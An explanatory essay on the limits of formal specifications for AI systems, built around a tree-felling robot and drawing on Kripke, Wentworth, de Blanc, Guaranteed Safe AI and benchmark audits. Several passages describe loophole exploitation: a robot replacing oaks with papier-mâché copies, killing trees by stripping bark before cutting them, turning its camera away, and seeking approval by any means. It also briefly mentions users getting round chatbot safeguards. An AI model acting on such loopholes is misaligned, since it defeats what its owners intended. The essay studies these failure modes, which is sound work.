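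Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, describes a similar practice in computer security. Researchers verifying a security system typically assume that nobody can break its encryption. Paulson, who works on verification, says that every such assumption has to be dealt with somehow, though not necessarily by another proof. For the drone, the list of assumptions might look like this.

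| Claim | How one could support it |
|---|---|
| The program finds the largest number on any list | Proof |
| The computer runs the program as the semantics describes | Testing the hardware and using error correction |
| Each number is the height of a tree in metres | Measuring some of the trees again |
| Nothing in the wood is higher than the tallest tree | A survey, or a sensor on the drone |
| The owner wants the drone to fly ten metres above that height | Asking her |

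The proof makes the first claim about as certain as anything in engineering, but it doesn't make the other four more likely to be true. After a crash, an investigator should therefore look at those four.

Asking the owner may not be enough, either. Smith imagined a refrigerator contract that specified temperature, power use, cost and volume. A cold plastic bag might satisfy it, and so might a refrigerator that throws objects across the kitchen when someone opens the door. Buyers don't think to rule these out because they rely on the manufacturer's common sense. Similarly, the drone's owner may not mention that herons are nesting at the top of the tallest tree.

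## Can a formal specification settle what an AI system is supposed to do?

Suppose the owner of a wood buys a robot to clear dead timber and gives it one rule, "Do not fell living trees." Her engineers write the rule in logic:

$$\forall x\,\forall t\,\big(\text{Tree}(x,t) \wedge \text{Living}(x,t) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{Fells}(x,t)\big).$$

Suppose a formula specifies that a robot must never fell a living tree. A computer could check the robot's program against this formula, but someone first has to connect the formula's term "Tree" to something the robot can measure or compute. Smith argued that a proof only compares one formal description with another. A proof therefore can't show whether that connection correctly identifies the trees in the wood.

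### Three ways to supply "tree"

The engineers could write a definition, such as "a woody plant at least five metres tall". The robot can easily apply this by measuring height. But a one-metre oak sapling doesn't count as a tree under this definition, so the robot may cut down every sapling in the wood. The engineers could add "or able to grow to five metres", but then the robot has to predict how tall each plant will grow. Stumps are also hard to classify. Hazels and limes often sprout again after someone cuts them down, so a stump 30 centimetres high may still be alive.

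They could instead train a classifier, a neural network that learns from photographs people have labelled. It can learn that saplings count. But a living stump can look just like a dead one in winter, so the classifier may confuse the two, and the people who labelled the photographs may have done the same.

Even with a highly accurate classifier, a large share of the trees the robot fells can also be living ones. Suppose the wood has 100,000 living trees and 500 dead ones, and the classifier recognises every dead tree but wrongly rejects one living tree in 1,000. The robot fells every tree the classifier rejects, so it fells 500 dead trees and 100 living ones, which means that one in six of the trees it fells is alive.

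Or the engineers could look inside the robot's world model for a latent variable that tracks trees, and use that. The essay *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* explains how this could go wrong. People will treat a convincing papier-mâché tree as a tree, so a system that predicts their behavior needs a variable for "a person would call this a tree", which isn't the same as "this is a tree". The two almost always agree, so engineers who search for the variable that best fits people's labels may find the wrong one. They can test it only with fakes they know about.

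In this wood, the mistake would only make the robot leave a fake tree standing. It would matter more if the owner had asked the robot to keep a thousand trees there, because it could then fell the oaks and put up papier-mâché copies. A reader of the essay suggested that a system that learned from a person's live reactions would have to learn what real trees are. The author replied that the copies would fool that person too. Another reader thought a concept of trees that includes such copies might be good enough for a system that doesn't pursue its goal very hard, and the author found this plausible. It is probably true of a robot that only clears dead wood.

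### When is a wrong answer a malfunction?

Suppose the robot fells a larch in January, when the tree has no needles. The owner calls this a malfunction. The manufacturer replies that the robot uses "tree" to mean a woody plant in leaf, so it made no mistake. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) sets out an argument that no fact about a speaker or a machine could settle such a dispute. Kripke took the argument from his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein and did not claim it as his own view.

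Kripke's example is addition. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some limit of this kind, and Kripke chose a small one for convenience.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic tells you that if you want to use "plus" as you always have, you should say 5, because you have always meant *quus*:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

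Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. You might answer that you learned a method, which was to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic says that by "count" you meant "quount", which gives 5 if either original heap had 57 marbles or more.

You could also say that you were always disposed to answer 125. Kripke objected that some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished adding them, so your dispositions don't cover every sum. He also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry, we say that she adds badly, not that she correctly computes a different function. A disposition explains what a person will say, but the dispute is about what she should say.

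Kripke argued that an engineer can't determine what a machine is supposed to do just by inspecting it. A complete wiring diagram shows what a calculator will do in every condition, including when a wire melts, but it doesn't show which outputs are errors. Someone could have built the calculator to produce exactly that output when the wire melts.

Hähnle's Java program, which gives a negative number when it counts past its limit, is a real case much like quus. The negative number is an error for someone counting the world's trees but the right answer for a programmer who wants the numbers to wrap round, and the circuits are the same in both cases.

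Kripke thought that people judge whether a machine has malfunctioned by comparing it with the program its designer intended. This works for the larch if the engineers had larches in mind. But the sceptic can then ask what makes the engineers' intention about trees and not about woody plants in leaf. The comparison works less well for a trained classifier, since nobody chose its rule. The engineers may never have thought about living stumps, in which case they had no intention about them.

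The philosopher Ruth Millikan gave a different answer in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990). A male hoverfly chases a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how her image moves across his eye. Any number of bizarre rules fit every turn male hoverflies have ever made, but only the ordinary rule explains why those turns led them to females. A fly that departs from this rule has therefore failed to do what its ancestors were selected for. Teleosemantics extends this idea to trained systems, but for the robot, the answer depends on its training data. If every photograph was taken in summer, "woody plant in leaf" explains the classifier's success about as well as "tree" does.

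Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, proposed that we stop looking for a fact about the individual. We say that someone means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with ours often enough. Foresters call a larch a tree in January, so by their standard the robot made a mistake. But a community has also done only a limited number of sums, so the sceptic can ask what the community meant by "plus". Its practice also doesn't settle cases where its members disagree, as people do about logs.

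Few philosophers accept the sceptic's conclusion, which would make his own words meaningless, but his point about machines holds up better. An engineer needs a standard from outside the robot to tell which of its actions are malfunctions. A formal specification can be that standard, but someone still has to decide whether "Tree" applies to a bare larch.

### What the owner cares about

The robot works for the owner, so perhaps it should learn the standard from her. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that it is hard even to define what such a system would be learning. The owner wants her trees to be alive, not just to look alive, so what she values isn't a matter of her own sense data. It isn't a matter of molecules either, since people cared about trees before anyone had heard of molecules. She values trees, which are latent variables in her world model. Wentworth represents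 a person like her as choosing the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$E[u(Z) \mid a],$$

where $Z$ stands for the latent variables and $u$ for how much she values each way they could be. The $E$ means that this is her estimate. She wants $u(Z)$ itself to be high, but some of the variables in $Z$ may not correspond to anything outside her world model. For example, Wentworth asks what an AI system should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts, if there are no ghosts.

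A system that works from the estimate can go badly wrong. In another of his examples, it shows someone pictures of possible futures and asks her to rank them. One future contains a genocide in a country that gets little attention. She usually misses it, but she ranks that future low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The system may conclude that she wants genocides kept out of the news. Asking her to rank the system's possible actions instead would help only if she could predict their effects. Some actions might not fit into her world model, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval farmer's.

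Her behaviour doesn't supply the missing information. Her actions depend on her estimates, including the mistaken ones, and they reflect her concern only for things she thinks she can affect. She may care about the happiness of people she will never meet, but nothing she does would show how much.

The system may make bad predictions if it uses her world model, but its own model may contain nothing that her values could be about. Wentworth thinks this is much less of a problem for "tree" than for "ghost", because trees share a pattern that any good predictor could find.

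A reader replied that theorists shouldn't be the ones to decide what to do about ghosts. People often find that something they cared about doesn't exist, the reader argued, and the system should learn how they would want to handle it. That seems right, but the specification then depends on what a person would endorse after reflection, which is even harder to define in logic than "tree".

### When the ontology changes

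A rule can also lose its connection to the world when a system improves its world model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) imagined a system that knows classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. When the system switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects in its ontology and may not appear there at all, so its goal has nothing to apply to.

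The robot could have this problem in a stand of aspens. At first its ontology treats each trunk as a tree, but then the robot learns that 300 trunks are growing from one root system. If the whole organism counts as one tree, the robot could cut 299 trunks without felling a tree.

One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal by what the system's sensors detect, since the sensors stay the same. De Blanc rejected this because sensor readings are only a proxy for what the builders want. A robot with the goal of never seeing a felled tree could achieve it by turning its camera away.

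He proposed translating the goal instead. Let $U$ be a function that assigns a value to each state in the old ontology $O_0$. If $\phi$ maps states of the new ontology $O_1$ to states of the old one, then $U \circ \phi$ assigns a value to each new state. De Blanc let $\phi$ return probabilities and added a second map in the other direction. He chose the two maps so that each ontology, translated through them, would match as closely as possible the other's predictions about the effects of actions and what the sensors would detect.

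De Blanc tested the method on a system whose model of the world is a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand on the one at the right-hand end. The system can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square about equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1 and the other squares got 0, as one would hope.

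The same maps give a stranger result if the system's goal is instead to stand on the second square from the left. By de Blanc's figures, the values of the five squares would be 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, so the middle square would be about half as good as the goal. Whether that is right depends on why someone wanted the system on the second square, and neither ontology includes that reason.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It needs a finite number of states and unchanged sensors, and it is too slow for large ontologies.

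A translation theorem by Wentworth and Lorell would help with part of the problem. If the owner's concept of a tree is a natural latent and the robot meets the theorem's other conditions, then some function of the robot's latent variables gives the value of her latent. This would guarantee that a translation exists, but it would not provide the translation or show that a real wood meets the conditions. One condition is that the owner and the robot make the same predictions, but a system usually changes its ontology because the new one predicts better.

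Even a perfect translation of a request into a formal language could leave out something important. *The Language of Bird* is a short fictional conference talk from 2028 about a programming language that captures human concepts exactly. A programmer can ask for a strawberry on a plate and get one, but the request doesn't include "and don't kill anyone in the process", because people take that for granted.

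The owner's rule has a similar gap. The robot can kill an oak by stripping a ring of bark from around its trunk, and then cut it down without ever having felled a living tree.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that testing isn't enough for powerful AI systems. ChatGPT's developers, for example, evaluated it for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper's 17 authors, who include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee instead. Their proposal has three parts:

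- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs would affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

The world model for the forestry robot would cover the wood, the saw, the weather and any walkers. The guarantee might be that the robot has less than a one-in-a-million chance of felling a living tree that day.

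The guarantee depends on the world model being right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the world model has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers $n$ steps should hold in the real world with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, that is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

The paper grades specifications from level 0 (none) to level 7 (a complete statement of everything people might want in every context). At level 3, people write limited rules by hand, such as the five-metre definition of a tree. At level 4, the top level is written in logic, and neural networks supply concepts that are hard to define, as the classifier does for "tree". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and warn that an easily measured substitute for such a concept may work in normal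 conditions but fail once a system starts to optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

They suggest that specifying a whole system is sometimes easier than specifying one of its parts. Engineers can require that a self-driving car doesn't hit anything without defining the correct output of its object detector. Similarly, the owner could require that the robot's saw never cut living wood. This covers saplings and sprouting stumps without defining "tree", though the robot still has to find out what is alive.

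### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson made five objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Like Smith, he pointed out that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

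Dickson also thought the most serious threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a DNA synthesiser can't make anything harmful, he argued, one would have to simulate how viruses affect whole human bodies over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of a single very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need detailed data about the body they were simulating, but a years-long Google project had mapped only about a millionth of one brain.

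He expected AI systems to get better at finding proofs, but not to solve these problems of modelling and data until it was too late. He also asked how a buyer could know that her synthesiser was the one in the proof, with no hidden faults or back doors. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also argued that biologists know far too little for such a proof. He favoured verified software, but said it was no substitute for work on AI safety.

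A reader complained that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than the one in the paper. Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, and a machine can compare a DNA sequence with a list without simulating anyone's body. The reader has a point, but the narrower guarantee protects less, because a new virus wouldn't be on the list.

Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, answered several critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argued that a world model doesn't have to be exact as long as what it implies is true. For example, "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody knows what the temperature will be. A guarantee can also limit a probability, or cover only a short period, after which someone has to verify the system again. A monitor can compare the world model's predictions with what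 happens and switch to a more cautious backup system if they differ.

This caution sometimes makes it unnecessary to settle what a word means. The forestry robot could treat anything that *might* be a living tree as one, including saplings, stumps and bushes, and the owner would lose only some dead timber. But suppose she also wants it to clear young sycamores and spare young oaks. Mistaking either for the other would now lead the robot to do something she doesn't want, so it has to tell them apart correctly.

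Dickson is right that such guarantees are only as reliable as their assumptions about the world. Ammann answers that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions, and that hers at least requires people to write them down. That is a good reason to build world models, but it doesn't show that anyone can build an adequate one for a wood, let alone for everything a chatbot's answers might lead people to do.

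### Where the work stands in 2026

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas, called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple led it at first, and Ammann now directs it. Its aims in 2024 were to show that AI systems could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful systems should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper" that would check their outputs.

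The programme has since changed direction. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped one strand of the work and widened its plans for verification tools. In the new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training AI systems to building tools that AI agents can use to produce verified software and designs. The first applications are in cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in 2027 but is still funding new projects. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a call for proposals that opened on 4 September 2026.

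The new aim is more modest, since verifying software is easier than verifying the effects of a powerful AI system on the world. It also makes specifications more important. Ammann writes that as machines do more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to check. The programme therefore also supports research on helping people say what they want and on combining the views of people who disagree about acceptable risks.

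### How specifications fail in practice

A software test is a small formal specification. It gives a program an input and checks the output. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real projects, and an AI system solves one if its code passes the tests. The system can't see the tests and has to work from a written description of the problem. OpenAI had software developers screen the problems in 2024, partly to remove unfair tests.

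In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because AI systems often failed them. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 82 problems, or about one in six of the full set. For example, a test might require a function name that the description never mentions. The rate is probably lower among the problems OpenAI didn't audit, since systems usually solved those. Even so, people had already checked the problems for such flaws and missed these.

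People can also easily make mistakes when translating a requirement into logic. Suppose the owner says, "Don't fell anything until the inspector has approved it." Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, where "A until B", in its standard sense, also requires B to happen eventually. If the inspector never came, a robot that kept waiting would violate the formula even though it was doing what the owner asked. A system that tried hard to satisfy the formula would have a reason to get the approval by any means it could.

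In *VERINA* (2025), Ye, Yan and colleagues tested how well language models could write formal specifications from descriptions of short programming tasks. A good specification has to allow every correct output and rule out every wrong one. Only about half of the best model's specifications did both. Newer systems probably do better. But the researchers could mark the answers only because they already had correct specifications for these tasks, and the owner of the wood has no correct specification to check against.

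Developers of language models also write specifications in ordinary language, in long documents about how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote requests that set two reasonable principles against each other, and gave them to 12 language models. The models' behaviour differed significantly on more than 70,000 of these requests. OpenAI's models were much more likely to break OpenAI's published rules on the requests where they disagreed most with each other. Some of the rules contradicted each other, and others were open to several readings. The researchers also asked three models to judge whether answers followed the rules, and the three agreed only moderately. The researchers designed the requests to cause conflicts between principles, so the results don't show how often such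 conflicts happen in normal use.

Clearer rules help. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for AI* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows two methods from the law: rewriting ambiguous rules, and telling interpreters how to approach a text, much as legal conventions guide judges. Both methods made a panel of interpreters more consistent across 5,000 scenarios. But a consistent panel can still be wrong. Its members could all agree that a sprouting stump is not a tree, and the owner might still want to keep it.

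### From sorting a list to looking after a wood

A specification can completely settle what it means to sort a list of numbers. The output must be in ascending order, and each number must appear as often as it did in the input. If you leave out the second condition, a program can pass by always returning an empty list. With both conditions, every list has exactly one correct output.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark described a similar case, a neural network that had learned to add. An automated method worked out what the network was doing and wrote it as ordinary code. The researchers then used Dafny, a verification language, to prove that the code was correct for all numbers, not just those in the training set, so it doesn't compute quus. Kripke's sceptic could still ask what the plus sign in the specification means, but people can use Dafny without answering that question.

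These tasks are easy to specify because the program receives the numbers that the specification is about, so it doesn't have to recognise anything in the world. Sorting place names requires one more decision, because Swedish puts Å after Z and English speakers usually file it under A. Once someone has chosen an alphabetical order, the task is as well defined as sorting numbers.

Some safety requirements can be made almost as definite. A computer can block logins without the right password, and a DNA synthesiser can reject any sequence on a list. People make the difficult judgment beforehand, when they decide who gets a password or what goes on the list. The owner of the wood could likewise have a forester tie a radio tag to each dead tree, and let the saw run only within a metre of a tag. The robot would then not need a concept of a tree, but the forester would have to decide whether to tag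 a stump with one green shoot.
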